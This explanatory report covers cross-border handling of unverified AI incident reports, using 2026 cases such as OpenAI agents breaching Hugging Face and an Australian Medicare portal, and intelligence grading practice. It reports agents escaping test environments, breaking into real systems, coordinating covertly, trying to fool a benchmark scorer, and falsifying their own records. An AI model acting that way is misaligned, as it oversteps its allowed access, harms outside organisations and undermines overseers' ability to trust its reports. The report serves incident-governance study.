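# Handling unverified reports of dangerous AI behaviour shared across borders

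## What is an unverified AI incident report, and who decides where it goes?

An AI incident report is an account of something dangerous that an AI system has done, or appears to have done. Many of the reports from 2026 concern agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to run code, open websites and send messages with little human supervision. An agent running in one country can reach a computer in another within seconds, so the people who first notice trouble may answer to a different government from the people at risk. Those who notice it then have to choose whether to warn the other country immediately, using unchecked evidence, or to work out what happened first.

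A raw report is a first account of an event, such as a log, transcript, alert or tip, that someone passes on before anyone has assessed whether it is true or what it means. An assessed report is one whose evidence analysts have checked and interpreted, with a stated level of confidence. An early notice is a short message that something may have happened, which the sender issues before finishing the analysis and later updates. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, moved from early notice to assessed report. The company announced a break-in on 16 July 2026 while still working out the damage, published a technical reconstruction eleven days later, and afterwards corrected parts of that reconstruction.

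There is less agreement on what kind of event deserves a report. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA) proposed a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside feels the effect. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information, a control incident originates from the AI system. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response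 Practices* explains. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, is now called CAISSI in such documents.

### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a government tester in country A is running a cyber exercise on an agent that a company in country B built. A monitor flags unusual traffic leaving the test network, and the agent's log appears to show that the agent entered a hospital's network in country C. The tester does not know whether the agent got in, or whether anyone in country C has noticed.

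Something close to this has happened. On 28 July 2026, the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent had acted without approval against real people and organisations on the live internet. The models came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

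The tester in country A would hold the model's name and version, the prompts that set the task, the monitoring alert, and a log of tool calls (the commands the agent issued and their results). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the evidence investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. It adds that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to work) may hold material nobody else can see, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance recommends that developers keep much more, including the model's weights, network logs and the tool calls that controls rejected.

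The rest of the evidence is in the victim's server records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. The company's investigators reconstructed these from the agent's sandbox logs and correlated them with their own platform logs.

The evidence in the hospital case is in three countries. A has the commands, B has the model, and C has the records most likely to show whether anyone got in. The tester probably cannot finish the analysis before sending anything, because it would require asking the hospital to check its servers, and that request already amounts to sending a raw report.

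### Why such reports are hard to read

NIST, NSA and CISA refer to agents' "nondeterministic nature", meaning that the same model with the same instructions can behave differently from one run to the next. In UK AISI's challenge, about 8% of runs went wrong. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, a foreign partner who repeated the challenge ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing, and would need roughly 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The true odds vary by model. The runs covered seven models, but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). Either way, a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the report was false.

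Both AI agents and the people watching them can also confuse tests with real use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website after a misconfiguration left its test environment open to the internet. OpenAI said the model took the site for part of a simulation (Mint, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The opposite mistake is just as possible in the hospital case, since the "hospital" in the log may be a mock-up that the tester's own colleagues built for the exercise.

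It can also be hard to tell whose agent was responsible. OpenAI learned that it was behind the attack on Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A victim may know even less. The hospital in country C may see only connections from an address in country A, and could reasonably conclude that A's government is attacking it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the British-American think tank GovAI, includes more reliable attribution of agents among its recommendations.

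The agent's motive is probably the least reliable part of a first account. In late July Fortune (2026) described the agents at Hugging Face as looking for answers that would let them pass a benchmark test. A month later METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. A first log may not even show whether the agent acted on its own or followed instructions that an outsider had planted in its input, and under the US definition only the first is a control incident.

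Records of an incident can be misleading. Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, reported that the agent in the UK AISI case modified earlier records after someone challenged it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, advises victims to treat an agent's account of itself "as just a claim, not evidence". Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the US agencies similarly advise that humans verify the key facts and that any model helping with the checking come from a different family than the one under investigation.

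### Who can release a report, and who can stop it

A report usually starts with a developer, tester or victim, then goes to an agency in the same country and on to a foreign partner. Somebody can stop it at each step, often without meaning to.

At an AI developer, an engineer or a monitoring team has to recognise that an alert matters. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that in September the company began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

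After that, security chiefs, lawyers and executives decide, and they have reasons to wait. McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand a written record of harm in court. Companies may also delay for more innocent reasons. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, because it wanted to complete its internal investigation, a choice it later regretted. Fischer and Presta, who recount this in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so much of the discretion stays with the company.

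A tester's freedom to report depends on who employs it. A private evaluator may owe the developer confidentiality. A government institute can go to its own ministers, and UK AISI published its account a week after the discovery. But a government tester in that position is also reporting on itself, since the traffic came from its network and its set-up may have contributed. In the UK case, misconfigured prompts in some runs had made the task harder and pushed the model towards more transgressive methods. Outsiders need a developer's cooperation to check its account. METR's investigators worked for six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact what they published.

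Victims who notice an incident need nobody's permission to describe what their own servers recorded. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules in force.

At the national agency, the gatekeepers are whoever reads the inbox, the analysts who validate the claim, and the officials who decide how far up it goes. OpenAI's email about Medicare took nine days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official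 in charge of designing the process.

Sending the report abroad is a separate decision. The agency's leadership or its ministers can refuse, release it, or release it with a caveat, a written condition that limits its use or onward sharing. Intelligence services add a source grade and keep control over where the report goes next. The tester in country A also has to choose whether to warn C directly, tell B's government, or ask the company in B to contact the hospital. Each additional intermediary can delay the warning. A developer can also bypass its own government, as OpenAI did when it wrote directly to an Australian agency.

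### Sending something false, holding something true

Suppose the tester warns country C, and the log turns out to describe a mock hospital. Staff at the real hospital may have disconnected systems needed for patients and spent a night searching healthy servers. Country A has embarrassed itself and cast suspicion on a company in B, and C's officials may respond more slowly to its next warning. A stream of such messages is also harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, calls it "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to any decision the recipient has to make.

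If the tester waits and the intrusion is real, the hospital loses the hours in which it could have closed the account or preserved its logs, without knowing that it had a choice. Country A faces the consequences later, when C finds out. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to apologise to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for the Medicare delay, and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

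That lesson deserves somewhat less weight than the well-known cases suggest. Incidents become famous because they were real, so these cases are bound to include true reports that somebody held back. When a foreign agency quietly discards a false alarm, no inquiry follows, so the harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate.

It is also easy to mistake slow detection for slow reporting. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. A rule about forwarding raw reports could have shortened only the last few days, and shortening the rest would have required better monitoring.

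### Sharing, reporting and response

People arguing about what a company or government "should have reported" often treat separate activities as one. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
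| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

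The hospital case falls under all of these headings. Calling the hospital so it can lock an account is response. Sending a formal notice to a regulator is reporting, and whether anyone has to send one depends on how the law defines an incident. Telling other testers how the agent reached the internet is sharing. The same log may be used for all three, but they require very different levels of certainty. The hospital can act on a suspicion, a regulator has to know enough to classify the event, and other testers gain little until somebody understands the cause.

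The Forum and GovAI disagree about where unconfirmed signals belong. The Forum holds that near-misses, false positives and other precursor events generally fit voluntary sharing better than formal reporting. It worries that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings, and it also objects to deadlines that leave no time for analysis. GovAI wants mandatory regimes to include near-misses, with pilot safe harbours (legal protection for those who report candidly) to encourage early reports.

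The Forum's view calls for some caution because its members are among the companies that would carry the duty, but its point about volume holds regardless. The larger difficulty is the Forum's limited reach. It has so far piloted its sharing agreement among member companies, and was still exploring exchanges with governments when it published the brief. It also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to Frontier Model Forum slides for a NIST workshop that same week. A hospital in country C is on neither channel, and would depend on somebody in A or B deciding to call.

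## How did word of the 2026 incidents reach other countries?

A case similar to the hospital one happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. Nobody in Australia noticed, and OpenAI told the agency concerned 83 days later. The other well-documented incident that summer was the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed it first, and OpenAI told the company about the likely connection on the day OpenAI found the evidence. Several more incidents became public between July and September, but fewer dates are known for most of them.

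### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. According to a timeline that Information Age compiled from government emails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it moved on to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

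OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face affair. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. The email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The Straits Times dates the breach to 18 June, which is correct in American time, so counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, one too many.

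OpenAI was choosing to wait only during those last 29 days, while it finished its internal investigation. It could use its own logs to work out what the agent had read and written on the server, but not whether anyone else had used the same weakness. That probably mattered more to Services Australia than a full account of the agent's behaviour. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, so others could probably have used it all summer.

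A second delay began once the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team found it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily review of the inbox. On Monday the team began checking whether the weakness was real, and its chief gave other technology executives in the agency an initial warning. The weakness was confirmed on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

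Services Australia, much like OpenAI, chose to check first and tell others later. It had a better reason to wait, since a message in a public inbox may be a hoax or an exaggeration, and it strengthened the system's defences while it checked. It was also much faster than OpenAI. But the national bodies that heard last were best placed to ask whether other agencies had the same problem, and some did. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

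Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach to the public in late September, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) covered it on 24 September. In the days before he revealed it, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI then apologised publicly and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee.

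At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly. He agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. He also said the company welcomes a mandatory reporting regime. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did unintended things. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It was using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

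That review makes the promise of immediate notice harder to keep than it sounds. An automated search of that size will probably turn up many suspicious events that no human has examined, and some will be false alarms. If OpenAI reports each one immediately, the reports will go to inboxes like the one at Services Australia, which somebody checked once a day.

The hour-by-hour account above comes from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled on 23 November at a senator's request. The breach has led to a government task force and a rapid review by agencies, and has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

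### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company, so its case did not cross a border the way the Medicare case did. It is still worth following closely because both sides published what they knew at each stage.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face's records date the first action it recovered to 9 July and the agents' entry into its production systems to 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, but that it did not know which model was involved. It raised two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model without any, but both were wrong. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so for several days there was a criminal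 complaint against unknown persons over what was actually a test that had gone wrong.

The company reached this stage quickly because it used AI models to analyse the attackers' logs. It estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack data, so it switched to an openly available model running on its own machines. A victim without that option would have taken longer to analyse the logs and had a stronger reason to send out a warning before finishing.

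OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the matter on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged odd behaviour inside OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, which prompted the exchange about revoked credentials that revealed OpenAI's role. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face also replied that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

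Neither company had made the connection from its own records. A policy of finishing the analysis before contacting anyone would have kept OpenAI from getting the evidence it most needed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after the victim's disclosure.

It is harder to say when OpenAI first knew that something was wrong. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another, which they were not supposed to do, and reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, and the tests resumed on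 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance.

On 6 July, a day after responders found the damage, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product that the agents had exploited. Security teams routinely report such flaws to the vendor, which can fix them. There was no equivalent recipient, inside or outside the company, for the observation that the agents were secretly working together, and it was not passed on for weeks.

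### What the first accounts got wrong

OpenAI labelled its 21 July announcement preliminary and continued to amend it. In that post, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence pointed to models that were fixated on solving a benchmark test and had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. A week later, it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other outside services, and that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

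Many people wanted OpenAI to release more details sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, then published it on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. The same day, two staff members of METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the chief scientist of Redwood Research (an AI safety group) published their own findings.

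The largest correction concerned the agents' motive. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many believed their assigned tasks were impossible and had already worked out how to produce the expected answer by other means. They also believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

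OpenAI's August accounts do not fully agree with this, or with each other. Its summary describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. The technical report still describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference may be mainly in emphasis. But OpenAI had been investigating for five weeks and had given the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, and the two sides still had not agreed on one description of the agents' motive. Any motive given in a first report is therefore probably a guess.

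The practical parts of the first accounts held up better. On 16 July Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. That advice was still good after the company learned who the attacker was and after METR revised the account of the motive. The 21 July post was less useful to the owners of the four other services, because it did not mention those services.

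It also did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July, and said only that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI may not have connected those warnings to the attack by then. Still, a developer's first account of its own incident is likely to be least detailed on the points that embarrass it, and a foreign recipient should allow for that.

The outside review by METR and Redwood concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, and they did not see the company's report before publication. The dates on which OpenAI noticed things therefore come largely from the company itself, except for the exchange on 20 July, where Hugging Face could contradict its account. Agents had also falsified some entries, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

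Hugging Face also corrected its account, replacing a strong claim that the agents had been after answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. Dubach argues that changing claims silently would be a failure of public reporting, but that corrections like these are not. That seems right, and it also applies to private reports. An early notice does little lasting damage if everyone who received it also receives the correction.

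In Thailand, for example, the national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, republished what the companies had already made public, three to five days late. Its *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) summarised Hugging Face's disclosure on 21 July, five days after the original and the same day that OpenAI named itself. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the agents had reached more organisations than OpenAI had first said, so Thai organisations got the correction as well as the original news.

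### The German wiki and other cases

OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour within weeks. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that the company had already kept quiet about it for weeks.

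OpenAI explained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training or testing. It added that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The first point is partly fair. Large numbers of unwanted posts on a dormant wiki are not obviously a security breach, and a company could reasonably have been unsure whom to tell. The Medicare breach was a much clearer case, and OpenAI had known about it for more than three weeks when it made the statement. It emailed Services Australia a few days later. Public criticism may have hastened the email, but the order of events does not prove it.

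Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May.

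UK AISI published its findings more quickly than OpenAI, about a week after it noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July. It had an easier job, with 122 runs to read instead of billions. Its announcement could also cause confusion because it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had to explain that the incidents at UK AISI and at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, were separate from that attack. A foreign agency that received all of these reports within a few weeks, several of them about the same companies' models, could easily have counted one event twice or treated two as one.

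### Who told whom, and how long it took

The table sets out the dates. A blank means that the accounts cited above do not give one.

| Incident | Event | Developer or tester knew | Affected party learned | Public learned | Days from knowing to telling the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (Australia) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | At least 29 |
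| Hugging Face (US) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 13 July, through its own monitoring; 20 July, from OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 0 |
| Four other services in the same incident | July | | | 28 July | |
| DSEwiki (Germany) | | Weeks before September disclosure | | 4 September, from outside researchers | |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | | | 30 July | |
| Google's test | May | | | September | |
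| UK AISI's tests | | 28 July | | Early August | |

At least two victims, the Australian government and the German wiki, were outside the developer's country. There were surely others among the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted, but the company has not publicly listed them all. OpenAI emailed Australia directly, without going through another government. Independent researchers made the wiki incident public, and Thailand followed the companies' own posts.

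None of these accounts describes one government warning another. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because governments tend to keep such warnings confidential, and the law enforcement agencies that heard from Hugging Face in July could have told partners abroad without announcing it. But if the US government had known about the Medicare incident in August and told the Australian government, the Prime Minister's office would probably not have had to learn of it through Services Australia's public inbox, so it is more likely that no government knew.

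### Why OpenAI waited in one case and not the other

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and told Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Between the two notifications, on 28 July, it said publicly that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

The Hugging Face attack was larger and more urgent, because agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network when staff traced it. The Medicare breach was two months old and came out of a backlog. Hugging Face had also already announced the break-in and had an OpenAI address in its evidence, so it would probably have identified the company soon anyway. Services Australia didn't know it had been breached. OpenAI could have gained a few days at most by staying silent in July, but in August it could have stayed silent indefinitely. If that difference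 influenced the decision, even unintentionally, developers will be slowest to report the incidents that victims have no other way of discovering.

One benefit of waiting was that OpenAI could say in its September email that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. A two-line warning on 12 August could not have included that reassurance unless OpenAI had already checked, and a health minister might have spent some days fearing that the agent had reached patient records. But Services Australia needed only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness for itself after the email arrived. If it had received the two-line warning in August, it could probably have fixed the weakness about four weeks earlier.

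Too few incidents have a usable timeline for 29 days to be treated as typical. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count and OpenAI's figure of 100 organisations measure different things, but both are far larger than the number of incidents with a usable timeline.

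Including the missing cases could raise or lower the average delay. If a company still hasn't disclosed an incident from June, there is no disclosure date to record, so any table like the one above omits the longest delays. It also omits the shortest ones if a developer phones a foreign agency within the hour, the agency fixes the problem, and neither sees a reason to publish. OpenAI's review of its older tests may fill in some of the long delays, but the public won't learn of the quick, private warnings unless the governments that received them disclose them.

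## How do intelligence services pass raw reports to foreign partners?

When OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived, staff at Services Australia had to work out for themselves how seriously to take it. Intelligence services routinely exchange unchecked claims, and their procedure spares the recipient some of that work. An officer grades the report, removes or disguises the source, and attaches written conditions. An authorised official then approves the release. If the claim later turns out to be wrong, the service should tell everyone who received it.

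Raw reports can leave an agency with less scrutiny than finished analysis. The FBI sends raw intelligence to other US agencies in a standard format, the Intelligence Information Report. The US Department of Homeland Security has procedures for reviewing and approving finished intelligence, but its *Production of Finished Intelligence* (2022) exempts the sharing of raw or unevaluated information. Analysts must also describe the sources of finished analysis well enough for readers to judge their quality, under *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Readers of a raw report may have little more than a grade and a few markings to judge it by.

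### Grading the source and the claim

The Admiralty Code, also known as the NATO system, is a grading system that British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. NATO and many national services still use it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
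| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources (newer wording: completely credible) |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on how the source has performed, and the number depends on how well the claim fits other information. On the older definition, a claim gets a 1 only when a separate source supports it. Officers should choose the two ratings independently, because a trusted source can repeat an implausible rumour (A5) and a source with a terrible record can pass on a claim that matches other evidence (E1).

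F is for a source with no track record, and 6 is for a claim that analysts cannot compare with anything they already know. Neither is the worst grade, although both come last in the table. Many first reports about AI agents would get one or both. A recipient who reads F6 as "probably false" will ignore some reports that only needed a quick check.

Suppose the cyber agency in country C hears about the hospital case in three ways. The grades below are one plausible reading, and another analyst might grade a step higher or lower.

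| Version | Grade | Reason | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer in country B sends its own log | B3 | The company's earlier logs were accurate, but this one does not show whether the hospital was real | Matching entries in the hospital's server records would make it B1 |
| A partner agency in country A sends a summary | B3 | The agency has a good record and the claim is plausible, but C cannot see the evidence | A copy of the log would let C grade the log itself |
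| Somebody posts the claim anonymously | F6 | Nobody knows the author, and the post has no details to compare with anything | A correct internal server name and time could make it F2 |

The log and the summary get the same grade, although C's analysts can inspect the log but have to trust the summary. The B on the summary applies to the agency in country A, which may be very good at relaying whatever companies tell it, but a single letter cannot also cover the company that supplied the information.

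Both documents come from one log. If C receives both, an analyst might mistake them for agreement between two usually reliable sources and raise the 3 to a 1, which would be circular reporting. The hospital's own records are the only independent evidence in the example.

The log also needs more than one grade. The developer's software records the commands, but the agent writes the explanation of why it ran them. Agents falsified some entries during the Hugging Face attack, so even a company with an excellent track record can pass on an account that its agent made up. An analyst could reasonably give the recorded commands a B and the agent's explanation an F. A new version of the model should probably start at F, because analysts may learn little about it from its predecessor's record.

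### Do analysts use the grades consistently?

In 1968, researchers found that evaluators mostly choose matching positions on the two scales, such as A1, B2 or C3. In 1978, another team found signs that the letter influences evaluators' choice of number, but not the other way round. The evaluators were not necessarily making mistakes, because reliable sources are right more often. But if the number mostly repeats the letter, the recipient learns much less from it than intended.

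B2 is reportedly the most common grade, perhaps because it lets officers express trust without sounding overconfident. The wording is also vague. One officer might call a source "usually reliable" if it is right 60% of the time, while another might expect 90%.

Recipients also have trouble with the codes. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains had to decide which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on a report about each camp. One report might be rated A3, for example, and the other C1. In a separate task, the captains assigned a probability to each code. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the earlier choice or were equal, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

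A more recent experiment involved 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from the UK. About 62% already knew the scales. Each analyst saw six codes and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the questions twice so the researchers could measure how stable the answers were.

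Both scales had large effects in the expected direction. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but A5 as more trustworthy. They gave more weight to the source when judging trustworthiness, even though the question was about the information, not the source. In country C, the same analyst may therefore give different impressions of the same code to an official who asks whether the hospital report is accurate and a minister who asks whether it is trustworthy.

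It is less clear whether mismatched grades make people's judgements unstable. Earlier experiments with a combined 57 participants had suggested that they do, and that analysts judge codes like A1 and E5 more consistently than A5 and E1. The later researchers noticed that the scoring formula favoured answers near either end of the slider, where people tend to place A1 and E5. When they used a different formula with the 74 analysts, judgements of matched codes were the least stable, and judgements of moderately mismatched codes, such as A3, were the most stable.

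The researchers then applied the new formula to the earlier data. The average error was 0.20 for moderate mismatches, 0.23 for large ones and 0.30 for matched codes, but only the gap between 0.20 and 0.30 was statistically significant. The new formula mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may itself be biased. When the researchers compared codes that should attract similar average ratings, C3 was significantly more stable than E1 but not than A5, and the evidence as a whole remains inconclusive.

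The researchers also gave the task to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, who responded much as the analysts did. Training may therefore make little difference, or the task may have been too abstract for it to help. Participants saw only the codes, not a report. An analyst at work would also read what the source claimed, which could reduce the inconsistency or add to it.

A sender should probably add a sentence explaining the grade code. "The log is genuine, but the hospital may be one of our mock-ups" is more useful to country C than "B3", and the tester could write it in a few seconds. However, none of these experiments tested adding such a sentence.

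### Removing the source

Before sharing a report, officers remove details that would reveal an informant, an intercepted phone line or a partner's help. In the US system, the result is called a tearline. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines a tearline as a part of a report that gives the substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. It has looser sharing restrictions than the original and, where possible, a lower classification. Its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. The Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives, which runs to at least December 2024, still includes the 2012 text.

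US agencies generally have to issue threat reports with a tearline attached. This explicitly includes threat reports marked ORCON ("originator controlled"). Some products, such as the President's daily brief, are exempt. Writing the tearline early saves time because the people who know the source decide what is safe to release before anybody asks. If a report has no tearline, another agency can request one. The originating agency should generally answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. The requester can suggest wording, but the originator has to approve it.

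When unevaluated information about a threat inside the United States identifies specific people, places, targets or methods of attack, the agency must issue it with an unclassified tearline that indicates how credible the source is. The label is "undetermined" if the agency cannot tell, and "potentially credible" if it has some basis for trusting the source. The agency should also add any context it can safely give about the source's credibility.

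These labels are simpler than the Admiralty Code, but they describe only the source. In the hospital case the tester has good reason to trust the monitoring system that raised the alert, so "potentially credible" would be a fair label. The main doubt is whether the hospital was real, and neither label expresses that. A tearline for country C would need to state it in words:

"An AI agent may have entered a hospital network in your country early this morning. The source is potentially credible, but we have not confirmed that the hospital was real or that the agent got in. Please look for connections from the address below and keep your logs. We will write again within 24 hours."

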